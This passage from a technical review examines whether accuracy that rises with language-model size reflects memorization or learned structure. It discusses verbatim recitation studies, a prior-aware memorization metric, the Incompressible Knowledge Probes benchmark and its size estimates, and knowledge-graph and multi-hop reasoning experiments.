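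After six passes over the articles, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters recited fewer than 1% of them on average. With 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 recited 47% and Llama 3.1 recited 67%. Models of that size recited about 5% of articles after a single pass. Singh and colleagues call this "catastrophic memorization" and suggest that it begins above a certain size.

All-or-nothing scoring may account for much of this jump. If errors were independent, raising the share of correct tokens from 91% to 98.5% would raise exact 50-token matches from about 1% to 47%. The comparison also included no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it can't show where the rise began. The single pass may not have been the model's first exposure to an article, because Llama 3.1's original training data already included Wikipedia.

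The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, recited over 10% of the control articles without further training. But during the additional training, it memorized more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for every size, caused the slower memorization. They ran the largest model only once.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

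An exact match does not show how the model produced it. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that the Pythia models could continue for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. Pythia is well suited to a size comparison because its models train on the same data in the same order. The classification uses simple rules:

- Recitation covers passages with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences, religious texts and web page boilerplate.
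- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a template, either by repeating a short phrase or by counting upwards, as in "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3".
- Recollection covers everything else, meaning passages that are neither common nor based on one of those templates.

Prashanth and colleagues chose six copies as the dividing line because perplexity differs most between memorized and unmemorized passages around that number. With many more copies, perplexity no longer separates them well.

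All three groups grew as model size increased from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and recitation remained the majority at every size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% to 11.34% of the passages reproduced verbatim. Reconstruction barely grew, because the smallest models could already complete repeating and counting patterns almost as well as the largest.

Reconstruction counts as learned structure, since a model can continue a counting sequence it has never seen. In these tests, reconstruction stayed nearly flat across model sizes while recall rose with size, the opposite of what the argument from size predicts. The comparison is limited because the patterns were so easy, and a harder rule could still separate small models from large ones.

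The growth of recollection suggests that larger models memorize a greater number of rare passages, which fits the lower exposure thresholds in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But recollection also includes any example that the rules for other categories miss. Many of its examples are legal or religious texts that differ only slightly from others in wording or numbering, and much of the code follows templates that the rules do not cover. Some of the growth could therefore come from larger models handling near-copies and complex patterns better.

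### Allowing for common phrases

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, address a related problem. After "The murder was committed by", a model might write "John Doe" because it has memorized that sentence, or because John Doe is a common placeholder name. For an opening p and a continuation s, Bayes' rule separates the possibilities:

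$$P(s\mid p)=P(s)\times\frac{P(p\mid s)}{P(p)}.$$

The left side is high if the continuation is common in general, which makes P(s) large, or if it is closely tied to this opening, which makes the fraction large. The prior-aware metric counts only the close tie as memorization.

1. Compute P(s | p), the probability of the continuation after its real opening. Discard the passage if this is below a minimum, set at 1% for four-token names and 0.01% for 50-token continuations.
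2. Give the model 5,000 random openings from the training data and average the probability of the same continuation after each. This estimates P(s).
3. Divide the result of the first step by the result of the second.
4. Count the passage as memorized if the ratio exceeds the model's average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

For example, "Saginaw Bay" at the end of a phrase about a tributary has a ratio of 2.9, so the name is only about three times as likely after the real opening as after a random one. "Autonomie Club", after "misguided members of the", has a ratio of 3,358.

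A more direct test is to train one model with a passage and another without it, then compare how well they predict the passage, but this requires a new training run for every passage. Tiwari and colleagues did this for 50 passages with a model of 124 million parameters. The results correlated with the prior-aware ratio at 0.71, so the ratio is a reasonable but imprecise substitute.

They then applied the metric to OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 to 13 billion. Larger models had more extractable passages and more that the metric counts as memorized, but the memorized share of extractable passages generally fell with size. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of extractable passages did not count as memorized, with the highest figures for names. Even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% did not count as memorized.

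Tiwari and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly reproduce text by generalizing from common or similar material. The evidence for this is better for names than for long passages. A four-token name passes the first step if the model gives each token an average probability of only 32%, so many extractable names may be good guesses. In a check on the OPT models, only 4 to 29 of the 50-token continuations were memorized, too few to give a reliable trend in the memorized share. The stock-phrase threshold also changes from model to model, although lowering it by up to half made little difference to the results for names.

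The metric also gives some odd results for individual passages. The examples that Tiwari and colleagues list as statistically likely include a scene from a novel in which a woman named Emma applies for work on a ship. Their high-scoring passages include standard terms and conditions that appear word for word on many websites.

### Whether the results conflict

Prashanth and colleagues found that a growing share of recited passages are rare, which suggests more memorization of individual texts. Tiwari and colleagues found that a shrinking share of extractable passages are memorized, which suggests less. But the two shares measure different things. A software licence with thousands of copies counts as recitation, not recollection, yet it can pass the prior-aware test because its wording depends closely on what comes before. A rare sentence made of predictable phrases counts as recollection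 but can fail that test.

With invented numbers, both trends can appear in the same pair of models.

| Kind of extracted passage | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies, closely tied to its opening | 80 | 120 |
| Few copies, closely tied to its opening | 10 | 30 |
| Few copies, likely after many openings | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The share of passages with few copies rises from 20% to 40%, as in the Pythia results. The share closely tied to their openings falls from 90% to 75%, as in the prior-aware results, even though the number of such passages rises from 90 to 150. The two papers also tested different models with different thresholds, and neither applied the other's method to its own passages, so it is unclear how much of the growth in recollection comes from predictable text.

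If larger models are better at completing predictable sentences, some of the rise in extraction reflects learned structure rather than pure recall, particularly when the continuation is only a few tokens long. Xu and colleagues' excerpts are much less open to this objection. The same models recited excerpts they had seen 128 times and failed on similar excerpts they had seen only a few times, so general skill at predicting prose cannot explain the difference. The larger models still recited far more of these excerpts when the prompts started at the excerpt's first token.

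## Obscure facts, where rising accuracy is read as recall

Some researchers reverse the argument from size and treat accuracy that rises with parameter count as a sign of recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI released in April 2026 and later revised, does this on a large scale. Li builds on a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rose log-linearly with model size. Within the BLOOM model family, this log-linear fit accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98).

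### Seven tiers of obscurity

The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. One tier 1 question asks for the capital of Norway, and one in tier 7 asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers but was little use for the harder ones, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't stored. Li took the harder questions mainly from Wikidata and databases of computer science publications, and left out questions that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on dates.

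Each question's tier depends on which of six reference models, ordered by increasing capability, answer it correctly. For example, a question goes into tier 3 if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Questions that all six miss go into tier 7. A model's score is the average of its accuracies on the seven tiers, with no deduction for wrong answers.

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, with an R² of 0.91. For mixture-of-experts models, size includes all the weights, even those that a given token doesn't use. Li excluded models that refused unusually often or that later training seemed to have damaged. In a related test on 100 models, the R² was 0.815.

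A tenfold increase in model size added 29.7 points to accuracy in tier 4 but only 7.2 in tier 1, where most models already score close to 100%. It added 2.2 in tier 7, where even the best models miss most questions. Accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and each curve begins to climb at a different model size. The average of the seven curves is close to a straight line. A test of recall can therefore produce a steep curve or a flat one, depending on how obscure its questions are.

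### Improvement with size but not with time

Li divides what a model learns into facts, which it has to store one by one, and procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training methods can fit into fewer parameters. If that is right, newer models should beat older ones of the same size on procedural tests but not on obscure facts. Accuracy that rises with model size but does not improve in newer models of the same size would then indicate recall.

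The benchmark for improvement over time is the densing law, a proposal from 2024 by Xiao and colleagues. It holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. Li fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy}=b_0+b_1\log_{10}N+b_2\,t$$

to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, where N is the parameter count and t the release date in months. In a fit without the date, a tenfold increase in size was worth 14.9 points. If the densing law applied to obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size should therefore rise by

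$$14.9\times\frac{\log_{10}2}{3.5}\approx1.29\text{ points per month}.$$

The fitted gain was 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The interval excludes the densing law's figure but allows for some improvement. At 0.13 points per month, a new model would match a year-old model about 1.3 times its size. That multiple would be nearly 1.9 at the top of the interval and about 11 under the densing law.

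The same kind of analysis gave different results on other benchmarks. At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points per month. Scores rose by 0.6 points per month on MMLU and 0.8 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Each comparison used developers' published scores for 10 to 30 models.

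Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, repeated the analysis on the original version of the benchmark. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, dropped the open-weight reference models, and tried two scoring rules. In every case the time trend stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero, well short of the densing law's prediction. They accept the finding but note that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts. They also suspect that the law may partly reflect developers using more and more computing power to train small models.

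That suspicion matters for the reversed diagnostic. If models of a given size can hold only so many facts, recall should stay flat over time, so a flat trend does favour recall on Li's questions. A rising trend is weaker evidence of procedural skill. A newer model may score higher on science questions because its developer trained it on more science text, or because the questions leaked, and both would raise recall at a fixed size. A flat trend could also reflect developers' priorities. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubted that very obscure facts are worth training on, in which case developers would have little reason to improve recall of small towns' founding years even if they could.

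### What a lookup table would score

Li explains the straight line using Zipf's law, under which a few facts appear very often in web text and most appear rarely. Larger models retain rarer facts. The benchmark gives this some support, as page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly on 78 questions with English Wikipedia page-view data. Accuracy seems to depend on how often the particular fact appears rather than how often its subject does. For the most prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%.

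Suppose the fact at rank i on the list has a frequency proportional to

$$\frac{1}{i^{\,1+\alpha}},$$

and that a model is nothing more than a lookup table. It holds the K most frequent facts out of M, with K proportional to its parameter count, and it fails on everything else. Its accuracy depends on how a tester picks the questions.

- If the tester picks evenly from the whole list, accuracy is K/M.
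- If the tester divides the list into tiers, each covering ten times as many ranks as the one before, and asks equally many questions from each, accuracy is about log K / log M.
- If the tester picks facts as often as they occur in text, the table fails only on facts below rank K. For a long list, their share of the questions falls roughly as K^(−α).

The table below gives the results for an invented list of 10 million facts, with α set to 0.35.

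| Facts stored | Even sampling of the list | Even sampling by tier | Sampling by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 43% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 57% | 97.0% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 71% | 98.8% |
| 1 million | 10% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same lookup table, which never generalizes, can produce three different curves when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of model size. Sampling the list evenly gives a late jump, sampling by tier gives a straight line, and sampling by frequency gives a curve that flattens.

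In this model, the log-linear rise comes from asking the same number of questions in each tier. Li attributes the rise to Zipf's law alone, arguing that the number of facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically, but under a power law that number grows as a power of the cutoff. Zipf's law can produce a log-linear rise by itself only when α is close to zero and the tester samples by frequency.

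Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out the corresponding result for the amount of training data. Hutter's algorithm stores every labelled example, repeats the label if the same item comes up again, and fails on anything new. After n examples it has probably met every item with a frequency above 1/n, which means all ranks up to about n^(1/(1+α)). Items below that rank make up a share of the data proportional to

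$$n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)},$$

so the error falls as a power law. If there are instead m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives the same contrast. A smooth power law can therefore come entirely from the frequencies in the data, with no learned structure at all.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) derives a power law in parameter count, N^(−α), by assuming that models learn separate units, which can be pieces of knowledge or skills, and that larger models learn more of them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) uses the same sum over units for tasks that a model either has or hasn't learned. The formula depends only on how often a model needs each unit, so we can't tell from the curve's shape whether the units are facts or skills.

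The lookup table also predicts how the exponents for model size and data are related. If the exponent for model size is 0.348, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit, the exponent for data should be 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26. Their fitted value was 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* similarly reports that the quantization model can predict the size exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training. Language models seem to gain more from additional training than the simplest lookup table would.

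### The same shape from the structure of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) obtain a power law differently in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their theory depends on how much of the preceding text a model can use to predict the next token.

1. Tokens that are further apart are less closely related. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the correlation falls as n^(−β).
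2. In a training set of P tokens, random error in measuring these correlations is about P^(−1/2). Weaker correlations are lost in the noise, so a model can use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable distance into this last expression gives the excess loss:

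$$L(P)-L_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.34 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.19. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the values were 0.27 and 0.94, which give 0.14. When they trained small models from scratch on each collection, the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. However, they had to estimate γ from trained models, because long contexts are too varied to count directly, so the prediction partly depends on the models it describes.

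Hutter's lookup table could also match these exponents, with α at about 0.23 for the stories and 0.16 for the articles. Unlike the lookup table, Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that the separate loss curves for short and long contexts should fall onto a single curve after rescaling, and they did. The theory applies only if a model quickly learns to use all the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect n-gram models to fail at this; these models rely on counts of token sequences, which makes them close to lookup tables.

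These experiments varied the amount of training data, not parameter count, and tested contexts of only a few tens of tokens. The two explanations are also compatible. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) combines them in artificial data with nested structure and Zipf-distributed features. Both may well contribute to a power law in the loss on ordinary text.

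### How much of the line comes from the test design

Li's method of sorting questions largely fixes the scores of the six reference models in advance. The third model answers a tier 3 question correctly and the second misses it, and Li drops any question that a weaker reference model answers correctly and a stronger one misses. The third model should therefore answer everything in tiers 1 to 3 correctly and nothing above, for a score of three-sevenths. The other models' expected scores can be worked out the same way.

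| Reference model | Parameters | Score implied by the sorting | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 29% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 43% | 47% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 57% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | unpublished | 86% | 86% |

A line through the implied scores of the five models with published sizes rises 17.4 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 that Li measured across all 93. The slope would have been gentler if the reference models had been spaced further apart in size. The 15.9-point slope is therefore mostly a result of how Li divided the scale, and is little evidence of how facts are distributed on the web.

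The filter could in principle create a trend even if the models were guessing. If all six reference models answered at random and were right half the time, only 7 of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers would pass the filter. On the surviving questions, accuracy would appear to rise steadily from one-seventh for the smallest model to six-sevenths for the largest. But a new model that also answered at random would score 50% in every tier, whatever its size. The filter can therefore create a trend in the reference models' results, and perhaps in those of close relatives that share their errors, but not in those of unrelated models.

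Two facts suggest that most of the trend is real. The filter removed only about 15% of the candidate questions, whereas it would have removed 89% if the models had answered at random. Although the four smallest reference models all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, the line also fits models from 18 other developers. The filter may still make the fit look tighter than it should. Li treats dropped questions as ambiguous, but if a fact happens to appear more often in a small model's training text, that model can also answer a question that a larger one misses. Removing such questions hides some of the influence of training data.

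Neither Li nor Sturb and LawrenceC report scores with the dropped questions restored. Li's main check was to leave out each model in turn and predict its size from the others, which barely changed the R². But a reference model left out this way was still used to sort the questions. SimpleQA is a more independent comparison, because Li's reference models were not used to sort its questions. Its scores also rose with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.90), but the fit covers only ten models.

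Tier 7, the hardest tier, also rewards guessing. SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, scored 18% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%. Half of the questions ask about researchers, and a model that names the right subfield gets half credit even if it can't name any of the person's work. Lucky guesses probably explain much of SmolLM2's score and some of GPT-5.5's.

### Working backwards from recall to size

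If recall rises predictably with size, a recall score should let us estimate a model's undisclosed size. Li's current estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The interval is so wide because recall rises slowly with size. Doubling a model's size adds only 4.8 points, so an error of 4.8 points in the score doubles or halves the estimate.

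Small changes in scoring have had large effects on the estimates. In the original version, a model lost a point for each wrong answer, but a tier score below zero counted as zero. This floor helped small models most, since they guess wrongly more often. It flattened the line and raised the estimates for large models, the highest being 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and 131 questions that they judged ambiguous or wrong, and got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion. They regard that figure as a sign of how unreliable the method is, not as a better estimate. Li replied with alternative settings that put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the benchmark could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version stopped deducting points for wrong answers.

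The size estimate also depends on how a model answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scores 77.3% when it reasons before answering and 60.1% when it doesn't. Those scores imply 2.2 trillion and 181 billion parameters, respectively. Across 30 such pairs, reasoning added 2.3 points on average, though it lowered some models' scores. Refusals also cause errors in the estimate because the benchmark counts them as wrong answers.

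*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead of obscure facts to estimate model size. A rare fact may be missing from one model's training data and common in another's. Texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* appear in practically every large training set, often many times, so differences in exposure should affect the estimate less.

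The method gives a model fragments of various lengths from many such texts and records how often it predicts the next token correctly. It also subtracts the model's accuracy on little-known texts, to separate memory of a particular book from general skill at predicting prose. Nikolić keeps both the adjusted and unadjusted scores because the adjustment adds noise. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, reduces these scores to the single number that best separates the models. On 19 open-weight models that use all their weights for every token, a curve relating this number to parameter count had an R² of 0.95. A separate test for identifying the larger of two models achieved about 90% precision and recall.

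Because the method includes the unadjusted scores, its signal partly reflects general skill at predicting English, not just recall. Nikolić also assumes that size matters more than any other difference between models, and acknowledges that the number could instead reflect another difference, such as training length, if that varied more than size.

These assumptions can fail badly for an individual text. Cooper and colleagues, for example, found that models of similar size reproduced very different amounts of *The Alchemist*. Nikolić averages over many texts to limit such errors and presents the results for closed models as lower bounds on their size.

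## Missing links in a knowledge graph, where the largest model is not needed

Many facts, unlike a company's founding year, can be inferred from other facts. If A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. A model that stored the first two facts and learned the rule in training could supply the third without having seen it. In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on missing facts of this kind. Past a certain size, adding parameters did not improve the answers, and with long training it made them worse.

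### Filling the gaps

A knowledge graph is a set of facts written as triples (head, relation, tail), such as (Washington DC, is the capital of, USA). Each triple is a link from the head entity to the tail entity. Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on an incomplete graph and then tested them on the missing links.

Their real-world graph was FB15K-237, a sample of Google's Freebase database with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. They replaced every name with a random number, so (Princeton University, state, New Jersey) became something like (113, 23, 45). This prevents a model from using verbal clues, such as guessing from the name Ivan Petrov that someone comes from Russia.

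The test has 1,000 questions, each with a head, a relation and ten possible tails, of which one is correct. Every entity and relation appears in the training data, but the correct triple does not. A model that only recalls its training triples should therefore score about 10%. A higher score shows that it learned some regularity, though perhaps a shallow one, such as which entity most often follows the given relation. FB15K-237 was not generated from written rules, so a missing link need not follow from the others.

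For more control, Wang and colleagues also generated artificial graphs:

1. A program draws random rules. Each one chains two to four relations together to imply another, as "father of a father" implies "grandfather".
2. It starts a graph with examples of every rule and adds entities one at a time. New links go mostly to entities that already have many, which gives the graph a few hubs, as on the web.
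3. At intervals, it adds every link that follows from the rules.
4. It then keeps a sample with a chosen number of triples and a chosen ratio of deducible triples to the rest.

A typical graph had 10,000 entities, 100 relations, 50 rules and 100,000 triples, with a ratio of 0.5. In these graphs, every test link followed from the training triples.

### Recall improves while inference gets worse

On FB15K-237, the training loss fell steadily as models grew. The loss on the missing links, which were held out of training, fell at first and then rose, and accuracy dropped slightly beyond a certain size. Testing the models only on their training triples would have missed this decline.

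In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that too many parameters can impair reasoning through excessive memorization. But their design made it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of overtraining. They trained the models on about 30 passes through FB15K-237 without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that discourages memorization. Larger models usually fit their training data in fewer steps, so a fixed number of steps overtrains them more.

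The version published at ICML in 2026, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, instead looks for the smallest number of parameters that is enough. In a talk with the same title, Wang (2026) describes the method as training for many steps, stopping early, and finding the smallest model that reaches the best loss. With early stopping, larger models match that loss instead of doing worse, so the decline comes from overtraining and not from size alone.

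*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper for the claim, since revised, that scaling can favour memorization shortcuts. Wang and colleagues have also become more cautious about applying their results to real language models. In 2025 they wrote that the results were "likely not directly applicable" to ordinary pretraining, and in the published version they dropped "likely".

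### The smallest sufficient model

The published version defines the optimal model size in terms of the best loss so far. Let $\ell_t(\theta,G)$ be the lowest held-out loss that model θ has reached within t training steps on graph G, and let $\ell^*_t(G)$ be the lowest that any model has reached. For a small tolerance ε, the optimal size is

$$N^*_t(G)=\min\{N:\text{ some model with } N \text{ parameters has } \ell_t(\theta,G)\le \ell^*_t(G)+\varepsilon\}.$$

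Wang and colleagues prove that this size settles down with enough training:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}N^*_t(G)=N^*(G).$$

The proof assumes that every model smaller than N*(G) stays clearly outside the tolerance ε, however long it trains. A model of the right size eventually comes within ε of the best loss and stays there, because the lowest loss so far can't go up. In the experiments, the optimal size shrank with more training and stopped changing after about 4,000 steps. The theorem does not explain the U-shaped curve, because using the lowest loss so far removes any later rise.

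The optimal size also depended on the graph. More entities, more relations and more triples all raised it. To combine these effects in one number, Wang and colleagues imagine someone wandering along the links in the least predictable way possible. Each step reveals log₂ λ bits about the next entity, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table of which entities link to which. If every entity has ten outgoing links, λ is simply 10. The step also reveals something about which relation comes next, on average Hʳ(G) bits. Multiplying by the number of entities, Nₑ, gives the graph search entropy:

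$$H(G)=N_e\left(\log_2\lambda+H^r(G)\right).$$

If a graph has 10,000 entities with ten outgoing links each, all with different relations, both terms are log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and the graph search entropy is about 66,400 bits.

Across the artificial graphs, the optimal size rose linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85), by about 124 parameters per bit, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Ignoring any constant in the fitted line, this slope implies roughly 8.2 million parameters for the example. The line came close to the observed optimum for FB15K-237.

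A second theorem gives this relation a theoretical basis:

$$N^*(G)=\Theta(H(G)),$$

which means that the optimal size lies between two fixed multiples of the entropy when graphs are large. The lower bound assumes that N parameters can hold only a number of bits proportional to N, and that random identifiers prevent a model from saving space by treating similar entities alike. The upper bound assumes that a few shared components, more of them where the outcome is less certain, can approximate the possible destinations from each entity.

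These assumptions come close to assuming the result. To prove the upper bound, Wang and colleagues construct a small transformer that looks up stored coefficients for each entity without applying a rule. A linear relation between size and entropy could therefore hold even for a model that is only a lookup table. The evidence that the trained models learned a structure is their scores on missing links.

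The rules themselves probably take up little space. Writing down 50 rules, each with at most five relations chosen from 100, takes about 1,700 bits, while recording the tails of 100,000 triples takes up to 1.3 million bits. This fits another result from the experiments, that changing the number of rules had no significant effect on the optimal model size.

### Why 0.008 is not comparable with 2 or 3.6

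Dividing the storage figures of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter by 0.008 gives 250 to 450, which might seem to suggest that inference needs that many times as much space as recall. In a talk, Wang compares 2 with 0.008 and concludes that reasoning is "far more data-demanding" than memorization.

However, the storage figures measure the information in the facts, while graph search entropy measures the uncertainty of a single step from each entity. The example graph has 66,400 bits of graph search entropy, but its facts contain 1.3 million bits, counting only the tails. By that count, its optimal model would hold 0.16 bits per parameter, about a twelfth of the 2-bit storage rate rather than a 250th.

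Graph search entropy also counts some information twice. If only one relation links two entities, knowing the next entity already determines the relation, yet the formula adds both. The parameter counts measure different things, because capacity is the most a model can store, while the optimal size is the smallest that reaches the best held-out loss. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different entropies and the greater difficulty of reasoning.

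### When longer training helps

In an earlier experiment, described in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that long training can improve inference instead of harming it. They studied two-step questions. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", a model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with "1964". This is implicit multi-hop inference, because the model has to answer without writing down the intermediate step.

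Their model, trained on a graph of 2,000 artificial entities, fitted over 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of unseen combinations correctly. After around 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly, which is a clear case of grokking.

Larger models went through the same stages in fewer steps. Accuracy could therefore rise with model size when measured partway through training, but it would be near 100% at every size by the end of training.

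Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute the change to the number of facts each solution has to store. In this run, the training data contained 7.2 deducible facts for every basic one, so memorizing everything means storing 8.2 facts per basic fact. The general solution needs at most two copies of each basic fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and increasing the decay made grokking faster.

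This may help explain the opposite result on missing links. Wang, Panda and colleagues used no weight decay, and their usual graphs had only 0.5 deducible triples for every basic one. By the same count, memorizing would take 1.5 facts per basic fact and the general solution up to two, so training would be unlikely to favour the rule. The tasks also differ, because a two-step question includes both relations, while a missing "grandfather" link doesn't show which chain of relations it stands for.

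The amount of training data can matter as much as its composition. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 design on two-, three- and four-step questions about 500 invented people, each with 20 relations. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions.

| Steps | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
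| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 1 million | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2 million | 100% |

Doubling the data took the same model from failure to near-perfect scores. The model needed that much data mainly because the relations could be combined in so many ways. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough to learn the four-step task. Training on easier questions first also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with the number of steps.

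Size did matter in one respect, the number of layers. The models looked up each intermediate person in a later layer than the last, and Yao and colleagues prove that the number of layers needed has a lower bound, which grows with the number of steps. A model with too few layers might fail however much data it is trained on.

### What a flat curve can mean

Karmim and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat across model sizes when the models had learned no usable rule. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and asked the models questions such as when someone's friend was born. One of the two groups they compared contained people who appeared in training only in their own biographies, never in a two-step example. GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters correctly answered 93% to 94% of one-step questions about these people, but only 1% of two-step questions.

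For people who did appear in two-step training examples, the smallest model answered up to 76% of new two-step questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that performance was limited by exposure to such examples rather than by model capacity. Their comparison covers only a sixfold range of sizes, but the smallest model's success with these people makes a shortage of parameters an unlikely explanation.

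Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed a similar failure without changing the model's size. In the two-step task from the grokking experiment, the model could not use facts in two-step questions if they had never appeared in a two-step example, even after 2 million training steps. Venuto and Venuto added a second copy of every basic fact, shifted by a placeholder token to the position where the second step of a question would occur. Accuracy on the previously unusable facts rose from near zero to perfect. The method worked only if the training data also included two-step examples and showed the facts from those examples in the shifted format.

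Performance that stays flat across the tested sizes can also start to improve at larger ones. In a part of *Physics of Language Models* from November 2026, no model reliably beat guessing on a very simple two-step question about birth years, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The prompt contained the necessary facts, and the models almost always answered one-step versions correctly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, against 33.3% for guessing, and only when the prompt had no background text. Larger models with more training data might do better.

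A plateau is therefore weak evidence of learned structure unless the test is held out and the scores are well above chance, because a lookup table also stops improving once it contains every tested fact. A high plateau on held-out questions does indicate structure, but so would a high score from a single model. The plateau also provides an estimate of how many parameters the structure and its supporting facts require.

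A decline in accuracy on held-out questions as model size increases can be more revealing, because a model that only recalls its training data would score near chance on them. A fall from well above chance therefore implies that the smaller models had learned some regularity. This doesn't mean that larger models cannot learn it, as the results with early stopping show.

*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) made model size more informative by predicting how much a model would have to store under each method of answering. Each invented person had 17 relations to other people and four other properties, which allows 357 two-step questions per person. Memorizing the answers separately requires storing all 357. Combining two lookups in different layers requires two copies of the person's 21 facts, or 42 in total, and reusing a single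 lookup requires only 21.

They trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters and calculated how many bits each would contain under each hypothesis. The bit counts under the two-copy hypothesis best matched the known limit of about 2 bits per parameter. The models answered held-out combinations but failed when a fact had never appeared in the relevant step of a two-step question, as that hypothesis predicts.

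With only four relations per person, some small models got stuck memorizing each two-step answer. They stored about as much information as memorizing every answer separately would require, and they failed on every kind of held-out question. The amount stored distinguished memorization from learned structure, which the direction of the size trend could not have done.

The method depends on knowing the capacity limit and working out what each hypothesis requires, which is much harder for ordinary text. Even on one-step questions, Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2. When they let models write out the intermediate person, the amount stored suggested a single reusable lookup, but some of those models failed on held-out facts that such a lookup should have handled.

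## Rare rules that only larger models learn

Wang, Panda and colleagues found that beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not help a model infer missing links. In other settings, larger models do learn rules that smaller ones miss. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) planted two artificial tasks in the pretraining data of language models and tested the models on held-out cases. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned the rules. This is the strongest case for treating better performance at higher parameter counts as a sign of learned structure, and the paper also explains why size should matter.

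### A floor that more data does not remove

Huang and colleagues argue that slower learning doesn't fully explain why small models trail large ones, so part of the gap would remain even after more training. In the usual scaling formula, the size term A/N^a does not depend on the amount of data, so a model with N parameters can never get below a loss of L₀ + A/N^a. If a larger model gets below that loss with a limited amount of text, the smaller one can't catch up with more training.

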